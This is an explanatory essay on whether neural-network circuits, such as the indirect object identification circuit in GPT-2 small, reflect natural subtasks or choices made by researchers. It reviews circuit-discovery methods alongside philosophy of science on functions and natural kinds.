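# Do neural network circuits reveal natural subtasks, or subtasks relative to the explainer?

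## How researchers find a circuit for a task

A neural network is a large mathematical function whose parameters are learned from data rather than set by a programmer. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its developers can inspect every number inside it, but the numbers are unlabeled, and nobody wrote down the procedure that leads from the input to the output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, try to recover such procedures. In the 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compared this work to reverse engineering a compiled program. In his analogy, the parameters are like the binary file, and the researcher has to work out which parts of memory hold which variables before any instruction makes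 sense.

A circuit is a small set of a network's components, and some of the connections between them, that researchers hold responsible for a particular behaviour. To explain a circuit fully, researchers identify the parts that matter and assign each one a job, usually a step, or subtask, in a procedure that a person could follow.

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object of the second clause, so the task is called indirect object identification, or IOI. GPT-2 small is tiny by present standards, and researchers now run similar searches on much newer models, but the IOI circuit is still the usual test case. The way Wang and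 colleagues arrived at it shows most of the decisions that go into a circuit explanation.

### A transformer as a graph

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It turns each token of the text into a vector (a list of numbers) and updates these vectors through 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP ("multilayer perceptron") block. An attention head moves information between positions in the text. At a given token, it computes weights over that token and the earlier ones, takes information from the tokens with high weights, and adds a transformed version at the current position. Researchers say that the head "attends" to the tokens with high weights. An MLP block transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the end of the text into a score, called a logit, for every token in the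 vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability.

What makes circuits possible is the way these components communicate. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described the transformer as a set of components around a shared running state, the residual stream. Every head and every MLP block reads from the stream and adds its output back into it. At any point, then, the stream is the sum of the original token vector and everything that earlier components have added:

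input to component *i* = *y*₀ + *y*₁ + … + *y*ᵢ₋₁

Here *y*₀ is the token vector and the other terms are the outputs of earlier components. Because the input is a sum, a researcher can treat each term as a separate connection, or edge, and change what one head contributes to a particular later head without changing what it contributes to anything else. Every component therefore has an edge to every component downstream of it, including those many layers away. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small. A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, typically a very small one.

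The explainer has to choose the nodes of the graph, because the network does not determine them. Wang and colleagues used attention heads at particular token positions. Others use whole heads and MLP blocks, or single neurons. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used features in *Zoom In*, the essay that introduced much of the vocabulary of circuits. A feature is a direction in the network's internal space that responds to something like a curve or a dog's head. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, doubt that heads and neurons are the right units, since a single one often responds to several unrelated things.

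### Describing the task

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) describes the workflow that circuit researchers already shared. Researchers start by choosing a behaviour, a set of prompts that bring it out, and a number that measures it. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 sentence templates, filling in random names, places and objects. Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, and the network gave the right name the higher logit 99.3 per cent of the time.

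The logit difference compares only the two names, which narrows the behaviour being explained. GPT-2 small gave the right name a probability of only 49 per cent, so about half of the probability went to other continuations. The measure captures how the network ranks Mary above John, but not why it predicts a name in that place.

The contrasting prompts narrow the behaviour further. Researchers find the parts that matter by comparing the network's workings on the task with its workings on similar prompts where the task is absent. Whatever stays constant between the two sets, such as the grammar of the sentence, drops out of the explanation. Wang and colleagues kept the same templates but put in three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated and no answer was correct. They considered comparing against an average over the IOI prompts themselves, but rejected it because every one of those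 prompts repeats a name, so the average would have preserved the fact that the circuit has to detect. Hanna and colleagues later set up IOI with another contrast, changing only the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely. Both contrasts are reasonable, but they pick out slightly different things for a circuit to explain.

The prompts, the contrasting prompts and the output measure together make up the task description. People write it, and they write it with an eye to what they can explain. Wang and colleagues said openly that they chose IOI partly because it admits an interpretable algorithm:

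1. Find all the names in the sentence (Mary, John, John).
2. Remove any name that occurs more than once (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

At this point, the algorithm only describes a way to get the right answer. Researchers need experiments to test whether anything inside GPT-2 small corresponds to its steps.

### Cutting connections

Once the task is described, the analyst chooses the settings, which include the graph, how to disable a connection, how to search for the circuit and how large a circuit to keep.

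Ablation means disabling part of a network to see what changes. The crudest method sets a component's output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components rely on the missing component's average output. They instead replaced the output with its average over contrasting prompts from the same template. Conmy and colleagues preferred patching, in which the researcher runs the network on a contrasting prompt, stores its internal values, and then runs it on the original prompt with the stored value substituted at one edge. If the logit difference falls sharply, that edge was carrying information used in the task. The argument for patching is that zeros and averages can both push a network into internal states that no real input would produce. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* that the kind of ablation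 may change which circuit researchers find for the same network and task.

Wang and colleagues searched by hand. They started at the output, found the heads that directly affected it, then found the heads that affected those, and kept working backwards. Even a small network can have more than 32,000 edges, so later researchers automated the search, and three families of methods now dominate.

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy and colleagues, also works backwards from the output, testing the removal of one edge at a time. If removing an edge shifts the network's output probabilities by less than a preset threshold, ACDC removes it permanently and runs the next test on the reduced graph. Whether an edge is kept can therefore depend on which edges were removed before it, and in one of their experiments the order did affect the result.

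Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of patching each edge without running the patch. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, multiplied the difference between an edge's values on the original and contrasting inputs by the gradient, the rate at which the output measure changes as the edge's value changes. Scoring every edge takes two forward passes through the network and one backward pass, and the researcher then keeps the *k* highest-scoring edges. In a small model that completes Python documentation, the estimates correlated only weakly with the effects of real patching (*R*² = 0.27). Overall, though, the resulting circuits matched hand-made ones better than ACDC's did. EAP-IG, a variant from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several points between the original and contrasting inputs, because the gradient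 at a single point can be close to zero even for an edge that matters.

Mask-learning methods treat the search as a training problem. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) introduced Edge Pruning, which gives every edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets the blend of its original value and its contrasting one. An optimiser adjusts all these numbers together to keep the output close to the full network's, under a penalty that drives most of them to zero. The method then rounds each number to 0 or 1. Bhaskar and colleagues used it on CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges, and matched the full model's performance on a logic task with about 0.04 per cent of those edges.

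Researchers keep developing new search methods, such as *MechRL* (2026), which trains a reinforcement-learning agent to delete edges, but someone still has to decide when to stop. ACDC needs a threshold, EAP needs a *k*, and Edge Pruning needs a target sparsity. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) applies EAP-IG to Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Llama 3.2 and GPT-2 small, tries a range of sizes starting at 30 edges, and keeps the smallest circuit that reproduces at least 85 per cent of the behaviour. Hanna and colleagues had aimed for the same figure. It is a sensible convention, but nothing in the network singles out 85 per cent, and a stricter standard would generally mean a larger circuit.

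### Faithfulness and overlap

The percentage in that rule is a measure of faithfulness: how closely the circuit, with the rest of the network ablated, reproduces the full network's behaviour. Wang and colleagues compared logit differences. Their circuit fell short of the full network's 3.56 by 0.46, which makes it 87 per cent faithful. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, later measured the same circuit on 200 new prompts of the same kind and got 3.119 against 3.484, or just under 90 per cent. To compare tasks whose measures have different ranges, Hanna and colleagues rescale the score:

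faithfulness = (*m* − *b*′) / (*b* − *b*′)

In this formula, *m* is the circuit's performance, *b* is the full network's performance on the original prompts, and *b*′ is the full network's performance on the contrasting ones. A score of 1 means the circuit does as well as the full network, and a score of 0 means it does no better than the full network when the relevant information is missing.

Faithfulness is the main reason for taking a circuit seriously, since an unfaithful circuit could describe a computation that the network does not perform. But it is less reliable for choosing between circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size from the same search method. In one set of comparisons, the circuit that scored better on a standard measure of faithfulness did worse on held-out tests in 13 to 24 per cent of pairs, depending on the method.

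Overlap compares two circuits with each other rather than with the network. It is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either, also called the Jaccard index or intersection over union. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 50 have an overlap of 50/150, or one third. Early work on automated search often judged a method by how well its circuits matched ones that people had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues showed that this can miss differences in faithfulness. Circuits from EAP and EAP-IG both shared most of their components with the reference circuits, yet EAP's were less faithful. Low overlap doesn't necessarily mean a method has failed, either. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found almost separate subgraphs of GPT-2 that all perform IOI.

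### Giving each part a job

A faithful subgraph identifies the parts involved in a task, but researchers must still work out what each part does. Sharkey and colleagues describe this step as less formulaic than the rest. Researchers guess at a part's function, design an experiment to test the guess, and revise it until they are satisfied. Their papers mostly present only the final description.

Wang and colleagues identified 26 heads in seven classes. Three Name Mover Heads, the nearest to the output, attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output. To check the copying, the researchers passed a range of names through the heads' weights. The input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. Four S-Inhibition Heads (the S is for "subject") reduce the Name Movers' attention to "John". When the researchers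 patched them, the Name Movers' attention to the first "John" went up. The S-Inhibition Heads pass on mainly the position of the first "John" in the sentence, and to a lesser degree the name itself. They get this information from Duplicate Token Heads, which are active at the second "John" and attend back to the first, and from Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads, which together reach the same result by a longer route. Two Negative Name Mover Heads make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that these limit the penalty for confident mistakes.

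The researchers matched the three main classes to the three steps of the algorithm: Duplicate Token Heads to the first, S-Inhibition Heads to the second and Name Movers to the third. The match is only approximate. The first step is to find all the names, but the heads assigned to it detect a repeated token. The negative heads and the MLP blocks, which the researchers left running throughout, don't correspond to any step. Removing any one MLP block after the first layer did little harm, but removing all of these later blocks together destroyed the network's ability to do the task.

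Wang and colleagues found the seventh class unexpectedly, when they ablated all three Name Movers at once and the logit difference dropped by only 5 per cent. Other heads had taken over the copying. The researchers picked out the eight with the strongest effect and called them Backup Name Mover Heads. Four of these closely resemble ordinary Name Movers, while the others behave differently as long as the main heads are intact; one of them, for example, normally copies "John". The researchers guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy.

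Backup heads complicate the method because the parts that appear to matter depend on what the experimenter has already removed. Wang and colleagues imagined a network with two identical circuits, either of which is enough to give the answer. One circuit alone would be perfectly faithful but would omit the other. They therefore added a completeness test, which requires the circuit and the full network to perform alike after any set of heads is removed from both. The IOI circuit passed with randomly chosen sets and with whole classes of heads. It failed when the researchers searched for damaging sets, with gaps of up to 87 per cent of the original logit difference. They also tested minimality, which requires every head in the circuit to make a difference in at least some condition, and all of them did. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads was about as faithful as the full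 one, so the researchers could not have chosen between the two by faithfulness alone.

### Two kinds of seed

Researchers can check a circuit by repeating the process and seeing whether the same circuit appears. They often describe the results by saying that circuits are, or are not, "stable across seeds". A seed is the number that starts a computer's random choices, and the phrase can refer to two quite different experiments.

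A training seed sets the random starting point from which a network is trained, so changing it produces a network with different parameters. A discovery seed controls the randomness in a search for a circuit within one fixed network. That randomness may include the choice of prompts.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) reran its discovery procedure on image classification with 40 random seeds and found nearly the same circuit each time, with a mean overlap of 0.973. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) also kept its networks fixed but redrew the prompts from the available sample, and the mean overlap was 0.561. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) addresses the same instability in EAP-IG and proposes a more stable way to score edges. The two overlap figures do not conflict, because the methods, networks and sources of randomness differ. Neither shows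 whether a newly trained network would contain the same circuit. To test that, researchers need several networks that differ only in their training seed, which is one of the things Sharkey and colleagues want from a standard research model. Wang and colleagues worked out their circuit in a single trained network.

### The universality hypothesis

The idea that separately trained networks contain the same circuits is older than the IOI work. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", a claim known as the universality hypothesis. They called it speculative but suspected it was true. Their evidence came from four image network designs (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50), in which detectors had turned up for curves and for boundaries between fine and coarse texture. They described this evidence as anecdotal, and it concerned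 a few simple features more than whole circuits. If the hypothesis held in its strongest form, they wrote, researchers could draw up something like a periodic table of visual features. If it were mostly false, circuit research would have to concentrate on a handful of important models.

If networks that shared only their task kept showing the same division of labour, this universality would save researchers effort and also give them some reason to think that the division belongs to the networks. This evidence would not be conclusive, because the division may instead come from researchers using the same prompts, contrasts and search method on every network.

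The IOI circuit doesn't settle whether the subtasks in a circuit explanation are divisions in the network itself or exist only relative to the person explaining it. GPT-2 small may really have one part that detects the repeated name, another that suppresses it and a third that copies out the other name, in which case anyone who studied the network carefully enough would find the same three parts. But Wang and colleagues chose a task with a tidy three-step solution and a contrast that isolates the repeated name, left the MLP blocks alone, and then sorted the heads they found into classes that match the steps. A different description of the task, or different settings, might have led them to divide the same network differently.

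## What "natural" and "explainer-relative" mean

Two careful researchers may divide GPT-2 small differently because one made a mistake, because they asked different questions, or because nothing about the network makes one division better than the other. A decomposition divides a network into parts with subtasks. It is natural if the network's own organisation makes it better than the alternatives, regardless of who is explaining the network or why. It is explainer-relative if it is better only given an explainer's question, method or standard of simplicity.

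Philosophers of science debated this distinction long before language models existed, mostly using organs, species and diseases as examples. They asked what it takes for a part to have a function, and when a category is more than a convenient grouping. Both questions apply to circuit explanations, which assign functions to attention heads and then sort the heads into classes.

### What gives a part its function

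Around 1960, philosophers such as Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel assumed that when biologists state an organ's function, they are explaining why the organ is there. On this view, vertebrates have hearts because they need something to circulate the blood. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) objected that circulating blood does not cause hearts to be there, and that an artificial pump would do the job too. He argued that functions instead explain how the whole system does what it does.

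One of his examples was an assembly line, which can make its product because each station can complete a certain task and the stations work in a certain order. The workers can do many things, but their function on the line consists of the abilities we cite to explain the line's output. If the line makes several products, a worker's skill may be essential to one and irrelevant to another.

Cummins turned this into a definition. In simplified notation:

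part *x* has the function of doing *F* in system *s*, relative to an analysis *A* of the system's capacity to do *G*, if and only if *x* can do *F* in *s*, and *A* adequately explains the capacity to do *G* partly by appeal to *x*'s capacity to do *F*.

For Cummins, a part has a function relative to an analysis. The heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Its function is to pump, relative to an analysis of how the circulatory system carries food, oxygen and waste. Cummins thought "The heart functions as a noise-maker" sounds wrong because people nearly always have circulation in mind. The sentence would not sound odd if a psychologist's analysis of some disposition appealed to the regular thump.

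Circuit explanations fit this definition closely. Wang and colleagues gave the S-Inhibition Heads the function of lowering attention to the repeated name, relative to an analysis of how GPT-2 small completes IOI sentences. The same heads may do something quite different in text without names. The definition still constrains what researchers can claim, because the heads must be able to lower that attention and the analysis must account for the network's performance. Researchers can check both with ablation and patching.

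Cummins saw that so loose a definition would let in worthless analyses, and he made one up. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, the sounds combine into a "circulatory noise", and the heart's ability to beat at various rates explains why the noise varies in tempo. All of this is presumably true, and there is little point in saying it. An analysis is more interesting, he suggested, to the extent that

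- the subcapacities are less sophisticated than the capacity they explain;
- they are different in type from it;
- the organisation that connects them is sophisticated.

These conditions go together. If simple parts of one type produce a sophisticated capacity of another type, their organisation must explain much of that capacity, as when a machine that can only store ones and zeros solves logic problems. In circulatory noise, sounds combine into another sound, so their organisation explains almost nothing.

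The IOI circuit does fairly well by this standard. Noticing that a token has occurred before is a different and much simpler ability than working out who received the drink, though copying "Mary" to the output is closer to the ability being explained. If researchers reported only that some heads push towards "Mary", others push towards "John", and the pushes add up, their account would be like an analysis of circulatory noise, even if every number were right.

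Critics say that Cummins's account still assigns functions to too many things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* gives Griffiths's example of a bit of dirt that lodges in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve. The dirt contributes to the pipe's capacity to control the flow, so on Cummins's account it seems to have a function. Millikan objects that the heart's thump would also count as a function, though biologists do not treat it as one. On the encyclopedia's reading, Cummins replied that no effect is the genuine function in an absolute sense, because researchers' interests determine which capacities need explaining. The dirt's contribution is uninteresting on this view because blocking a flow is neither simpler than controlling one nor very different from it. This reading makes Cummins sound more permissive than he was in 1975.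 He did concede that worthwhile analyses differ from pointless ones only in degree, but he also wrote that he could not take seriously the idea that all such distinctions are arbitrary.

Davies proposed a stricter rule that only parts of a hierarchically organised system have functions, and that an effect counts as a function only if it contributes to some larger capacity. A beating heart vibrates the breastbone, for instance, but this is not a function because it contributes to no larger capacity.

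Neander and others define function by history instead. On their account, pumping is the heart's function because natural selection favoured hearts because they pumped, whatever anybody now wants to explain. A diseased heart that cannot pump keeps that function on this account but loses it under Cummins's definition. Training is the closest thing a neural network has to natural selection, and Wang and colleagues appealed to it when they guessed that the backup heads came from dropout. But researchers would need to know in detail how each head developed to say what training selected it for, and most circuit studies examine only the finished network. Their claims are about what a head contributes to a task, so it matters where the task comes from.

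### Where the task comes from

Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, approaches this question through a dispute about psychology. Piccinini and Craver (2011) argued that a functional analysis is just an incomplete mechanistic explanation that describes what happens but leaves out the physical parts involved. Rumana thinks they are right about explanations of individual pieces of behaviour, unless functional analysis depends on something outside the mechanism. She proposes that it depends on the task.

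Rumana's main example is a memory experiment by Sternberg. Each participant saw a list of numbers, waited, saw a test number, and pulled one of two levers to report whether it had been on the list. According to Rumana, whether a response was correct depended on the ink marks standing for digits, the digits standing for numbers, whether the test number was on the list, and the meaning the instructions gave each lever. None of this is part of the mechanism inside the participant. Other philosophers prefer to define a task by what the mechanism does, or by what natural selection shaped it to do. Rumana finds that unpersuasive, but she argues only that if tasks exist independently of the mechanisms that perform them, then functional analysis is a separate kind of explanation, because it describes how a mechanism fits a task.

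She describes the fit as a mapping *f* from the task to the mechanism that preserves operations:

*f*(*x* • *y*) = *f*(*x*) ∗ *f*(*y*)

In words, combining two elements of the task and then translating the result into the mechanism gives the same answer as translating each element first and combining them there. Rumana points out that this condition is weak, because any chain of five steps can be mapped onto any other. Critics of the idea that physical systems compute have taken this general worry much further. To strengthen the condition, Rumana adds that each step in the mechanism must "register" the matching part of the task, as encoding a stimulus registers the digit on the paper.

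Even then, the task does not determine the details of the mechanism. Sternberg found that people took equally long whether or not the test number was on the list. He concluded that they compared it with every entry before answering, even after finding a match. Somebody who stopped at the match would have given the same answers, so Sternberg needed reaction times to distinguish the two procedures.

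The three steps that Wang and colleagues matched to the IOI heads are likewise only one way of getting the right answer. If the match holds, the network is organised somewhat like the task at a coarse level. A stronger claim would need evidence like Sternberg's, which distinguishes between procedures that have the same outputs.

Unlike Sternberg's participants, GPT-2 small received no instructions to do the task being studied. Its developers trained it to predict the next token of ordinary text, and researchers picked out IOI as a small part of that task. If a task is independent of the mechanism in Rumana's sense, English usage and the researchers set the correctness conditions for IOI, and there is still a fact about how the network meets them. But there may be no fact about the network that makes IOI a single task for it, rather than part of a larger task or a mixture of several.

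### Natural kinds and their mechanisms

Wang and colleagues sorted the heads of the IOI circuit into classes. Philosophers would ask whether these classes are natural kinds, like gold or electrons, which "carve nature at its joints", or groupings that only suit the person doing the sorting.

On a traditional view, every natural kind has an essence, such as the atomic number of gold. Biological species are hard to fit into this view because their members vary and no internal property seems to define them. Boyd therefore proposed that many kinds are homeostatic property clusters. Such a kind consists of properties that tend to occur together and the mechanisms that keep them together, and a member can lack some of the properties. Boyd described the unity of the cluster as "mainly causal rather than conceptual" (quoted in Slater's *Natural Kindness*, 2015). For a species, the mechanisms include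 breeding within the group, reproductive isolation from other groups, and shared selection pressures. De Canson's *Diseases as Homeostatic Property Clusters* defends a similar view of diseases, in which the underlying pathology explains why certain symptoms, treatment responses and prognoses tend to occur together.

Such kinds are useful because they support induction. If something causes the properties to occur together, finding some of them is a reason to expect the rest. Name Mover Heads would be a kind in this sense if attending to "Mary", copying names in general and raising the right answer's logit occurred together for a causal reason. A researcher who found a new head with two of these properties would then have reason to expect the third.

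In *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, Craver (2009) doubts that mechanisms can make kinds objective, because he thinks convention partly determines what the mechanisms are. He identifies three places where convention plays a role, and Onishi and Serpico (2021) give examples of them in *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms*.

Which mechanism defines a kind is partly a matter of convention. People can acquire HIV in different ways and end up with the same mechanism in the body and the same symptoms. In tertiary syphilis, one original cause can produce different mechanisms and symptoms. Grouping cases by origin therefore gives a different classification from grouping them by the mechanism now at work. Someone trying to prevent a disease might reasonably group cases by origin, while someone trying to treat it might group them by present mechanism.

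Whether two mechanisms are of the same type also depends partly on the explainer's interests. Researchers can make any two mechanisms match by describing them abstractly enough, or differ by describing them in enough detail. Craver argued that counting only the differences that have causal effects does not solve this problem, because every detectable difference has some effect, and judging an effect too small to matter depends on the researcher's interests. Grouping mechanisms by the kinds of parts they have does not solve it either, because researchers would then need an account of kinds for the parts.

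The third place is the boundary of a mechanism. Something counts as a working part only relative to something the whole does. Craver wrote that without purposes or goals in nature, there is "no principle for dividing the organism into working parts".

All three problems also arise in the IOI circuit. The Duplicate Token Heads and the longer route through Previous Token and Induction Heads deliver the same information, so they could be one type of mechanism or two. The MLP blocks, which Wang and colleagues left running as background, could be part of the circuit or outside it. A researcher could classify heads by how they arose in training or by what they do now.

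Slater replies to Craver by taking mechanisms out of the definition of a kind. He argues that a mechanism is not enough to make a cluster of properties dependable. The thermostat in his guest room, for example, keeps the temperature steady only while it has power and does not short out. He also argues that a mechanism is not always necessary. Two species of fruit fly that do not interbreed can still resemble each other closely, because they share an ancestor and nothing has made them diverge. On his view, induction depends on the cluster being stable, whatever the reason.

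The kind of stability that he has in mind is "cliquish". If Peg, Quinn and Ralph belong to a clique with Sarah and Tim, then seeing the first three at the mall is a reason to think that the other two are there. More formally, take a cluster of properties [*F*] and some smaller groups of properties from it, [*F*₁], [*F*₂] and so on. The cluster is cliquishly stable if, for many of these smaller groups,

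*p* □→ (having [*F*ᵢ] makes it probable that a thing has [*F*])

where "*p* □→" means "if *p* had been true, it would still have been the case that". This must hold for every supposition *p* that is consistent with the laws of nature and with the links themselves, and that is relevant to the inquiry. It must also hold when one supposition is added to another.

Which suppositions are relevant still depends on scientists' interests, since an ecologist and an evolutionary biologist care about different ones. Slater accepts this but denies that it makes kinds arbitrary, because once the relevant suppositions are fixed, scientists can be wrong about whether the properties cluster. He also allows that some kinds, perhaps electrons, would be useful to a discipline however its aims changed. These kinds come closest to being natural in the strong sense, meaning natural for any purpose.

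Onishi and Serpico think Slater has given up too much. In 2013, Burrows and Sutton reported tiny gears that synchronise a young planthopper's hind legs as it jumps. A biologist who had seen these gears in one nymph would expect to find them in others, because such a complex feature is surely not an accident. That expectation rests on an underlying cause, which a list of properties already known to cluster does not supply. Onishi and Serpico make a similar point about gold, whose properties change with conditions such as temperature. A chemist needs some idea of the process that connects solid and molten gold to treat them as two states of one substance.

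But bringing causes back in also brings back Craver's problem. Khalidi proposed that natural kinds are nodes in causal networks from which many effects follow. Onishi and Serpico consider a case where property *Q*₁ produces *P* when either *Q*₂ or *Q*₃ is present. A researcher could draw one node for *Q*₁ with either *Q*₂ or *Q*₃, two nodes for the two combinations, or one node for *Q*₁ with *Q*₂ and *Q*₃ as background conditions. These graphs describe the same process but contain different numbers of nodes, and so different numbers of kinds. Anyone who draws a circuit as a graph faces a similar choice.

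They conclude that interests will always play some part in identifying kinds, but that the kinds can still be objective. The world determines which categories serve whatever purpose people choose. Craver seems to accept both claims. Two years after his critique, he and two co-authors argued in *What kinds of things are psychiatric disorders?* (2011) that psychiatric disorders are "objectively grounded features" of the causal structure of the mind and brain, with fuzzy edges.

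### Three kinds of relativity

People who call a decomposition "explainer-relative" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

- **Question-relativity:** the best decomposition depends on what the researcher is asking about the network.
- **Method-relativity:** with the question fixed, different reasonable methods return different decompositions.
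- **Indeterminacy:** with the question fixed, no fact about the network, known or unknown, favours one decomposition over its rivals.

To distinguish them, let *B*(*q*) be the set of decompositions that tie for best answer to question *q*, given all the facts about the network, and let *R*(*q*, *m*) be the decomposition that method *m* returns for *q*. Question-relativity means that *B*(*q*₁) and *B*(*q*₂) differ for some pair of questions. Method-relativity means that *R*(*q*, *m*₁) and *R*(*q*, *m*₂) differ for some pair of methods. Indeterminacy means that *B*(*q*) contains conflicting decompositions for a single question.

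*B*(*q*) can have exactly one member for every question and still change from one question to the next, so question-relativity does not imply indeterminacy. For example, the heart contributes to circulation by pumping and to the body's noises by thumping, but anyone who said that the thump moves the blood would be wrong whatever their interests. Wang and colleagues and Hanna and colleagues used different contrasting prompts for IOI. If these contrasts lead to different circuits, each circuit may likewise be the single right answer to its own question.

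Craver's argument shows at most that "what are the mechanisms here?" has no complete answer until somebody supplies a purpose, which does not establish indeterminacy either. To establish it, a critic would have to produce two decompositions that answer the same question, conflict, and do equally well on every possible test. The causal graphs for *Q*₁, *Q*₂ and *Q*₃ are not a clear example, because a researcher may be able to translate each graph into the others, in which case they are one answer in several notations.

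Indeterminacy also doesn't follow from method-relativity, since one of the methods may be worse. For example, EAP can miss an edge that matters and that EAP-IG finds, in which case EAP-IG's result is correct about that edge. Methods can also agree despite indeterminacy, because methods that share a bias can all return the same decomposition when *B*(*q*) contains several.

Whether question-relativity rules out a natural decomposition, which has to be better "for whatever purpose", depends on how the answers to different questions fit together. In *The Components and Boundaries of Mechanisms*, Kaiser distinguishes the components of a mechanism, which biologists identify by looking at one behaviour, from the parts of an organism, which they identify by looking at all its characteristic behaviours. Analyses of the heart as a pump and as a noise-maker concern different capacities, but both treat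 the heart as one part. If the circuits for many tasks divided a network in the same places and differed only in which pieces they used, those pieces would have a good claim to be natural. They would lack that claim if every new task required a new set of divisions, even if each question had a single best answer.

Between these extremes, naturalness may be a matter of degree. Onishi and Serpico give the example of Echizen and Matsuba crabs, which differ greatly in taste and price in Japan but belong to the same species. The names are brands that show where the crabs were landed. The distinction rests on facts and is useful for buying crab, but people say it isn't real, by which they mean that it serves a very narrow purpose. A division of GPT-2 small that worked only for 15 sentence templates and one contrast would likewise rest on facts but serve a very narrow purpose.

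### Tests for a natural decomposition

Researchers cannot observe naturalness directly, but they can test for its expected consequences, although each test can mislead. If a network's organisation really favours one decomposition, a thorough search should find no other that does as well, and independent methods should lead to the same one. That decomposition should also hold when the input changes in irrelevant ways, and it should support predictions about unexamined cases. If it comes from the task rather than an accident of training, it should appear in other networks too.

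**Uniqueness** answers Craver's challenge most directly, because if a decomposition has no serious rival, little is left to settle by convention. But a second solution doesn't always conflict with the first. Cummins pointed out that the function of the left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, even though the right kidney could do this alone. A search for "the" organ that removes waste would find two sufficient answers, and this wouldn't undermine the division of the body into organs. So when researchers find two circuits for a task, they need to know whether they have found two copies of one procedure, like the kidneys, or two conflicting accounts of what the network does.

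**Robustness** comes from Wimsatt, who argued in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination* (1981) that people have reason to believe in things they can detect, measure or derive in several independent ways. An error in one method is unlikely to reappear in another that works on different principles. Slater notes that Whewell had earlier taken the convergence of different classifications on the same categories as a sign that the categories are natural. But it is hard to know whether methods are independent. Wimsatt illustrated this with group selection, the idea that natural selection can act on whole groups of organisms. A series of mathematical models all implied that group selection was weak, but Wade showed in 1978 that they shared simplifying assumptions that counted against it. Agreement between circuit searches that use the same prompts, contrast and type of ablation is likewise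 weaker evidence than it looks, because the searches share assumptions.

**Stability across inputs** follows from Slater's account of kinds. A decomposition of how a network does IOI should stay the same when researchers change details that don't matter to the task, such as the names. But researchers choose the range of changes, and a decomposition may be stable only within that range. Slater borrows an example from Lange, according to whom people of entirely Native American heritage have blood type O or A because the small group that crossed from Siberia happened not to carry the allele for type B. A doctor in an emergency can rely on this because nothing that could happen in the hospital would change it, although slightly different weather some twelve thousand years ago might have. Similarly, a circuit could be stable across every prompt that a template can generate but not across other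 prompts. Instability can also mislead, because a natural part may behave differently in different conditions, as gold does when it melts.

**Prediction in new cases** is hard to make precise, as Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Call something "grue" if it is first examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but only "green" seems projectible, meaning that it is reasonable to extend it to unexamined emeralds. A description of a head can likewise fit every prompt tested so far and be wrong about the next one. Goodman's solution was that words are projectible if they have a history of successful use in predictions. Projectibility then depends partly on the people making the predictions, which is a problem if we want to use it as a test of naturalness. Boyd avoids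 this by appealing to causal mechanisms instead.

Predictions can succeed by luck. Slater discusses Peacocke's example of a roulette wheel that lands on red a hundred times in a row. Someone who saw the first fifty spins and bet on red for the rest would win every time, but if the wheel is unbiased, the first fifty spins gave them no reason to bet on red.

Dennett proposed a more permissive standard in *Real Patterns* (1991). A pattern is real if using it to describe the data takes less space than listing every bit. The description may leave out some of the data as noise, so one person may prefer a simple pattern with many exceptions and another a complicated pattern with few, and both may make money betting on their predictions. Dennett thought there might be no further fact about which of them was right. A decomposition that passes his test has captured something about the network, but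 a rival may pass equally well, so the test cannot rule out indeterminacy.

**Reuse** is one way a decomposition can meet this standard. If a head does the same subtask in many tasks, one description covers them all, and researchers can predict the head's behaviour in a task they have not yet studied. ATPases, proteins that move ions across membranes, are a biological example. They occur in many different mechanisms in different organisms and, according to Kaiser, keep their properties when biologists study them in isolation. But a head may do different subtasks in different circuits, in the way that stirring, as Cummins observed, has different functions in different recipes and even at different points in the same recipe.

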